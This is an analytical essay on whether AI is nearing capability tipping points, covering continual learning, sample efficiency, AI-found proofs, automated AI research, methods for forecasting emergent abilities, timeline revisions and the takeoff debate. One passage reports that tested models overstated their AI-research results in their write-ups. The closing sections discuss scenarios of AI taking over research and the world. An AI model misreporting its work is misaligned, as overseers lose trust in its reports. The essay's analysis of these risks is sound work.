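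Developers use a model's context, the text it can read when it answers, as a substitute for lasting memory. The agent writes notes, and the software adds them to the context next time. This works well for facts, such as a client's preferred format, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as sensing when a negotiation is about to fail.

Context size is another limit. If an agent generated 50,000 tokens of relevant experience a day, it would fill a one-million-token context in 20 working days. The software would then have to summarise the record or search it for relevant parts, and either method can leave out important details.

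Most of the evidence that notes can help a lot comes from ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did far better once the harness preserved their reasoning, with no change to their parameters. But each game is short, and forgetting it afterwards wouldn't lower a system's score.

Longer projects have gone less well. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a team of AI agents produce a research paper from start to finish. Three failed, and the recurring problems included degraded memory and context and a bias towards defaults from the training data. We'd expect that bias if habits stored in the parameters tend to override instructions in the context.

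METR's time horizons are weak evidence about this ability, because METR compares agents with people who are also new to the project. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. A system could therefore have a very long time horizon and still start every task like a contractor on their first day.

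Developers could keep training a model on what happens on the job, but the same parameters support many skills, so an update that teaches one skill can damage another. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update meant as an improvement. A contest system that retrains itself on a single ARC puzzle avoids this problem because it only has to solve that puzzle, whereas a shared commercial model has to keep all its skills. It also mustn't reveal to one customer what it learned from another.

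To test for continual learning, an employer could have one copy of a system do a job for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy given all the files and the best possible handover notes. If the experienced copy still did clearly better, and did as well as before on its old skills, it would have learned something that the notes couldn't convey.

Continual learning could have large consequences because copies of an AI system can share parameters. If a developer could merge what the copies learned, a thousand copies that each worked for one day would together provide almost three years of experience. This is a strong reason to count continual learning as a possible tipping point. It is much less clear that it is a necessary one, since longer contexts and better notes may be good enough for many jobs.

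### Learning from as few examples as people need

A system is sample-efficient if it can learn a skill from few examples. This differs from lasting learning, because a system could learn a rule from two examples and forget it an hour later, or need a million examples to learn the rule but then retain it permanently.

People still seem far ahead of AI in some fields. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Baniodeh and colleagues trained their driving models on 447,000 hours of driving, more than 4,000 times as much.

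The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because the teenager has already spent about 16 years learning how people and objects move. But if we count previous experience, we have to count it for language models too. Du and colleagues trained fairly small ones on up to three trillion tokens, which would take someone who heard or read 30,000 tokens a day about 270,000 years.

For a user, the number of examples a finished system needs for a new task matters far more than the amount of experience it took to build. The evidence on this changed sharply in 2026. GPT-6 Astra, with its memory settings on, needed about half as many moves as the human baseline on the private ARC-AGI-3 games. On OpenAI's launch page for the model, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls this a "meaningful step change" and singles out how efficiently Astra learns in new environments.

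The Foundation's own results support this remark, though a launch page naturally quotes favourable ones. Anyone who says that AI systems can't learn a new task from little experience now has to explain those scores. The best available explanation is that the systems practised on similar games during training.

Driving still provides evidence on the other side. Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the company updated its software to prevent it, while a person told once to keep out of coned-off lanes would apply the rule to nearly any arrangement of cones. However, the cars run fairly small models that have to react quickly, so this doesn't show that the best language models would have the same trouble.

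A convincing test would use a skill that developers couldn't have trained their models on. Researchers would show people and the system the same demonstrations, one at a time, and plot their performance after each. They would need to repeat the test in several unrelated fields, including some that involve physical work. If the system's curve matched the human one throughout, AI would have crossed the threshold.

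Rare cases would then be much less of a problem. A car that could learn to handle a closed lane from one or two examples would not need examples of every layout, and a firm could train a system on the few dozen cases it has of an unusual problem.

### Inventing something new

Invention means producing a worthwhile idea that nobody supplied. It can involve choosing the question, finding the answer, or seeing that an old approach has failed and starting again. The ARC Prize Foundation evidently thinks AI systems have an "invention gap", because it intends its next test, ARC-AGI-4, to measure it.

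Mathematics provides the best evidence that the gap has closed, at least in part. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof discovered with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

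The Riemann proof was a collaboration, though *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier is stronger evidence of independent invention by AI.

That hypothesis concerned a problem called 3-SAT. It starts from a list of conditions on *n* statements, each of which may be true or false. Each condition involves up to three of the statements, and the task is to decide whether any combination of true and false meets them all. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis held that every method needs at least

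2^(δn)

steps in the hardest cases, for some fixed δ above zero. To refute it, someone had to find a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If the exponent were the square root of *n*, for example, 10,000 statements would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps and not 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That would still be far too many to carry out, but the difference in growth is enormous.

On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of such a method ten days earlier, with no human input. The algorithm was new and is hard to describe as anything other than an invention. Many results in computer science had been based on the assumption that nothing like it could exist.

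De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the Riemann proof doesn't provide that understanding. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This is a serious complaint about what mathematicians learned from the proof, but it doesn't make the proof less valid or new. People may come to understand such proofs later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

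The larger limitation is that people had already chosen these questions and recognised their importance. Lean also gave the systems a perfect test, since it accepts correct proofs and rejects incorrect ones.

### How AI systems do at AI research

Results have been much weaker in research on AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The tested models had never seen it. Despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully match the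 human method, even though they had already learned about it in training.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each one. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, and rejected both, with scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

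The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. They finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

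Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they might have preferred their own approach. Still, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either, and the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software.

One explanation for the contrast with mathematics is that a computer can check a proof but can't check whether a research question was worth asking. That fits the results of Kirgis and colleagues well. It doesn't fully explain those of Owen and Bye, because a computer can measure how much a training method improves a model. The speed and precision of feedback may matter as much. A model can try a step in a proof and get an exact answer almost instantly, while a training experiment can take hours and give a noisy result.

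Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* provides some support for the explanation. It describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task with quick feedback and a single number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list an earlier experiment of this type among those in which agents beat the human baseline.

Timing may also explain part of the contrast. Most of the models that failed at AI research came out before GPT-6 Astra, while an unreleased model found Anthropic's 3-SAT method. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports tests of newer models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the requirements on average. That's much better than a rejected paper, but an employee who missed about a third of the requirements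 would still need close supervision.

AI systems can invent solutions to well-defined problems, but it is doubtful whether they can choose problems well and recognise a dead end. To show that it can, an AI system would have to pick its own question and produce a paper that experts accept without knowing who wrote it. It would have to do this regularly, since a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. In mathematics, it would have to propose a new concept or conjecture that mathematicians took up in their own work.

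### Why automated AI research could bring other thresholds nearer

Better ways to learn on the job or from few examples would come from AI research. If AI systems could do that research, every other missing ability that depends on a better algorithm would probably arrive sooner. The improved systems could then do the research even faster.

Whether this loop accelerates depends on how long each doubling of AI capability takes compared with the one before, a ratio that works much like *k* in the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If every later doubling also takes a year, ten doublings take ten years. If each takes 80% as long as the one before, because better systems speed up the work, ten take about four and a half years. If each takes 120% as long, because good ideas get harder to find, ten take 26 years. A modest improvement in AI researchers could move the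 ratio from above 100% to below it, so automated research is a candidate for a tipping point. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which years of progress at the current rate happen within months.

There is already good evidence of some acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic. The investigators saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the speed-up.

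The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

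Under Anthropic's own definition of the threshold, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra concludes from METR's report that it already has.

This is consistent with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues recorded, since their agents did the engineering well but showed poor judgement. At Anthropic, people can supply the judgement while AI systems write the code and run the experiments, so AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do research alone.

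But such a division of labour limits how much faster a project can go. If coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. A discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, includes the same point, that producing code faster soon stops helping if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. For much larger gains, AI systems would have to take over more of the choosing and judging, or people would have to reorganise the work so that it needs less of both.

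According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a near-term limit, but it is weaker evidence about fully automated research, because the company's measured progress is mostly on tasks with clear answers.

Faster AI research would also help AI systems gain some missing abilities more than others. A few weeks of experiments in a data centre could produce a better learning algorithm, but a robotaxi company using it would still have to show regulators that its cars stay out of closed lanes. The cars can encounter those lanes only by driving in real traffic, which faster research would not speed up.

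## Can a threshold be foreseen before it is crossed?

Scaling laws forecast a model's average error well, but developers and regulators mostly want to know when models will start to succeed at tasks they now fail. Researchers have tried to predict this in several ways, each time looking for progress that an ordinary test score misses.

### Counting very rare successes

The simplest way to foresee a threshold is to let a model try each problem many more times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had small models attempt each problem until an answer passed, up to about 100,000 times. If it takes *K* attempts to get *r* passes, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. A model that passes once in 50,000 attempts scores 0.002%, while an ordinary test would give it zero.

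Hu and colleagues then worked out how this rate should grow. If the model's error on each token of the right answer shrinks according to a scaling law, and nothing keeps it from reaching zero, the success rate is about

e^(−c/N^α)

where *N* is the number of parameters and researchers fit *c* and α to the results of small models. Suppose α is 0.3 and a model with 100 million parameters passes once in 100,000 attempts. The formula then gives a success rate of 0.3% at one billion parameters, 5.5% at ten billion and 23% at a hundred billion. On a 100-question test, the two smaller models would most likely score zero, and the ability would seem to come from nowhere.

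Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Before training the largest, they predicted its score on a set of programming problems with an error of only 0.05%. The extrapolation was short, though, since the series already included a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On some other tasks, success rose faster than the forecasting formula allows, so a forecast would have been too low.

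The method needs a way to check answers automatically, and it doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses outnumber the rare real successes. It also takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to reduce that computation by estimating the results of many attempts from a limited number.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. If a program can recognise the correct answer, such a model may already be useful despite its very low official score.

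### Bringing an ability forward

A second method makes a weak model show an ability early. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it makes scores start to climb in weaker models than they otherwise would, and that more examples bring the climb further forward. They turned this into a forecast:

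1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its training, all of which do about as badly as guessing.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of data for the task.
3. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which scores begin to climb.
4. Fit a curve to these points and extend it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which stands for a model without fine-tuning.

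The curve was

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where *D* is the number of examples, *E* is the loss at which the climb begins, and the other numbers come from the fit. Snell and colleagues fitted it with a model of 3 billion parameters and checked it against models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks they tried, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss, measured with natural logarithms.

They then left out the best copies of the small model to see how early the method would have worked. For exam questions and school maths, it gave a usable warning when models had about a quarter of the necessary training computation, but for common-sense questions and judging grammar, it did so only once they had about half.

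A fourfold gap in computation gives little notice. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the computation needed for a given capability sixfold a year, so the gap would close in about nine months even if no company built a larger data centre. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which covered a thousandfold increase in computation, but for tasks on which smaller models had already begun to improve.

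Their one forecast beyond existing models is hard to check. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 0.16% of a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that scores would start to climb at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Testing this would require training a much larger Llama 2 on the same data, which nobody now has a reason to do.

### Reading one ability from many others

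Training a series of models is expensive, but hundreds of trained models are already public. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others. A single number per model accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three numbers accounted for about 97%.

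Call the three numbers S₁, S₂ and S₃. Roughly, they stand for general ability, reasoning and programming. Ruan and colleagues predicted a model's score on some other task with an S-shaped curve:

1 / (1 + e^−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b))

They fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* on weak models and applied the curve to strong ones. In the main test, they fitted the curve on 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 and tested it on the other 30. The method gave good forecasts for word unscrambling and questions in Persian, both of which Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. Forecasts based on training computation alone were much worse, since some model families perform far better than others with the same computation. When fitted only on models weaker than GPT-3.5, the curve also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

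Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The curves still fit, which is better evidence than a test on old data because nobody could have adjusted them to match the newer models.

The method still needs a few models that do slightly better than chance. It also gives only the general level of ability at which a task should become possible, so a forecaster has to find the date some other way.

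### How the formulas fare on newer models

Methods like these can fail when developers change how they train models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests for this by estimating, for each amount of pretraining computation, the score that only the top 2% of models beat, then checking whether that limit holds for models from the next few months. Up to March 2025, it held to within two percentage points on four of six benchmarks, but on hard maths problems it kept rising.

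The forecast failed in maths, where developers were making the most use of a new method based on test-time reasoning and checkable answers. The four successes were also a fairly easy test, because they compare old and new models that used similar amounts of computation. They don't show that the curve continues for models that used more.

*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) applies the approach of Ruan and colleagues to a handful of late-2026 systems. It tests how much language models improve at controlling robots over 17 rounds of refinement. The systems ranked in the same order by their average public capability scores as by the best result each reached. This suggests that general ability still carries over to different tasks, but predicting a ranking is much easier than predicting when a robot will become dependable.

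Forecasts can also raise false alarms. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) trained programs to predict scores on BIG-Bench from other results. The programs tended to guess too high, and sometimes predicted a sudden new ability that never appeared. They did best when they had seen similar tasks or related models, so they may be less useful for predicting an unfamiliar ability.

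Even a correct forecast of a model's performance may not predict whether people will want the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

### What people expected and what happened

Forecasters can also use judgement, but the people with the best information about driverless cars were badly wrong about how soon they would arrive. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to the technology within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla's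 robotaxi service started in 2025, with a company employee in each car. Brin and Musk had a commercial interest in optimism, but Karpathy made the same mistake in private after one perfect ride.

Expectations about ARC-AGI were wrong in the other direction, and the scores on versions 2 and 3 surprised even people who followed the tests closely. But those people had only made remarks without attaching probabilities, so nobody can properly score their accuracy.

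A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 allows a fairer check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions with the results at the end of the year. The survey included no question about ARC-AGI.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
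| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are impressive, but some of the forecasters had already seen scores jump. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered after that had to predict how scores would keep rising, but didn't have to foresee that the rise would start.

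People overrated AI in cars, but they can underrate it in the world as well as on tests. The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high". OpenAI did raise it, though one event can't show that 30% was wrong. Most of these forecasters already expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2040, so a lack of enthusiasm doesn't explain their low revenue forecast.

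### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its members, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

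Their forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous models had. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident.

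A much larger change came less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with even odds of arrival before 2029. By November, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

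The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November 2026. They then estimated new dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
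|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff say they get from AI | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per unit of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

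The earliest date deserves the most caution. The group's model generates many possible futures, and for this estimate the group kept only those with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The model gave the actual speed-up such a low probability that it may be wrong, in which case the few matching runs are a poor guide to what follows. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a plausible speed-up for May, the dates moved later.

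The other methods are less independent than they look, because they rely on the same METR report or on Anthropic's own figures. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the old one. If it were close to 1.3 times, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

A similar surprise appears in two pieces from the safety group Redwood Research. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) held that fully automated AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) then reported a time horizon on easy-to-check programming tasks about 20 times METR's, when its author had expected four times.

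So people who study this full-time, and who already tended to expect fast progress, did not foresee the acceleration even a few months ahead. The new dates could be right, but forecasts that can move by a year in one quarter are best read as a wide range, and they could be too early or too late.

### How often other technologies have jumped

Someone with no special knowledge of AI might start with how often technologies jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose the record for a machine's output is 600 units a day and has been rising by 2 units a year. If a new design reaches 800 units five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

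AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from questions posted on Facebook and Quora. It found data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridges to books. Ten events moved a trend forward by more than a century's worth of progress and clearly departed from its earlier course. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump.

That figure of one third is an upper limit, because people suggested the cases for looking like jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about four of 50 technologies had a jump of this size, and its author suspects that even four is too many.

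Averaged over time, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump. At that rate, a particular AI ability would have about a 1% chance of a jump in ten years, but the chance of at least one jump among 100 separate abilities would be about 63%. The yearly rate may be a poor guide for AI, though, because AI progresses so much each year. Large jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in these trends, which may be a more useful number for a fast-moving field.

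AI Impacts studied only two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. The 2012 network AlexNet, which many people remember as a sudden breakthrough, was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Not all ten events fit the definition of a capability tipping point, either. The definition calls for a modest improvement, but the steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, decided to build an enormous one.

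The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, fits much better. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how aeroplanes had gained speed and range for years without affecting the record for crossing the ocean, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. The first one that could was about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles made a similar jump in 1957. Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted that jump, since a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all.

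A forecaster who trusted the best theory of the time would have confidently ruled out high-temperature superconductors. These materials conduct electricity without resistance, which physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987, researchers found a material that did it at over 90.

People could foresee a threshold when they knew what it required and could measure how fast they were approaching it. The same is true of some AI thresholds. For example, a hospital that knows its translators' error rate can track a machine's error rate as it falls towards that level. But nobody has an agreed measure of the ability to invent new ideas or learn on the job, let alone an agreed score that would be enough.

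Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had at some point changed their rate of growth sharply, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

### Chimpanzees, humans and thresholds without a name

All these methods require somebody to name the ability first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are concerned with thresholds nobody has named. They argue on the book's website that because nobody knows which change in the brain set humans apart from chimpanzees, nobody can tell how far AI is from a similar threshold. Crossing it might take a model three or four times larger, or a new design and a decade of research.

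Yudkowsky and Soares's own figures make the simplest version of this argument doubtful. They put the growth in model size from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at about a thousandfold in four years, using an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. If size worked in AI as it seems to have worked in primates, models should have passed several such thresholds by then. They can answer that AI still lacks some other part, which could be true but is very hard to test in advance.

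The AI researcher Paul Christiano rejected the comparison in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build on what others had learned, so a chimpanzee slightly better at these things gained little from it. Once our ancestors lived in a way that rewarded such abilities, many easy improvements were available, and evolution made them quickly. AI developers constantly select for useful abilities, so they should find the easy improvements as soon as these become available, and a fairly good version of each ability should come before a very good one.

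The history of technology offers some support. Grace found that jumps were concentrated in features that are good to have but aren't a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, including unclear ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. We'd expect roughly this pattern if steady effort towards a goal smooths out progress, though Grace leaves open whether effort is the reason.

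Christiano's reply works less well for abilities that developers can't measure. Developers can select very effectively for correct proofs and working code, but they have no comparable score for noticing that a research project has reached a dead end. Possible improvements in that ability could therefore go unmade for years, much as possible improvements did in chimpanzees. If developers then found a way to measure and reward the ability, they might make many of those improvements at once.

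On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, measures such as the time horizon can rise smoothly up to the threshold without any sign that it is near. One company might then find the last missing piece and get far ahead of its rivals. Afterwards, researchers could draw a graph that makes the change look gradual, as they did when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Christiano, by contrast, expected weaker AI systems to spread through the economy first. In 2018, he predicted that world output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one.

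Events so far seem to fit Christiano's picture better. AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, well before any system could replace a human researcher. When AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, systems at two rival companies did it within weeks of each other. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect events to look this way until AI crosses a threshold, so these observations count only a little against them. An ability that appeared at one company with no weaker version anywhere else would be a stronger test, because Christiano would find it hard to explain.

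Gradual progress can still be fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. Weaker versions may still come first, but perhaps only by a few months.
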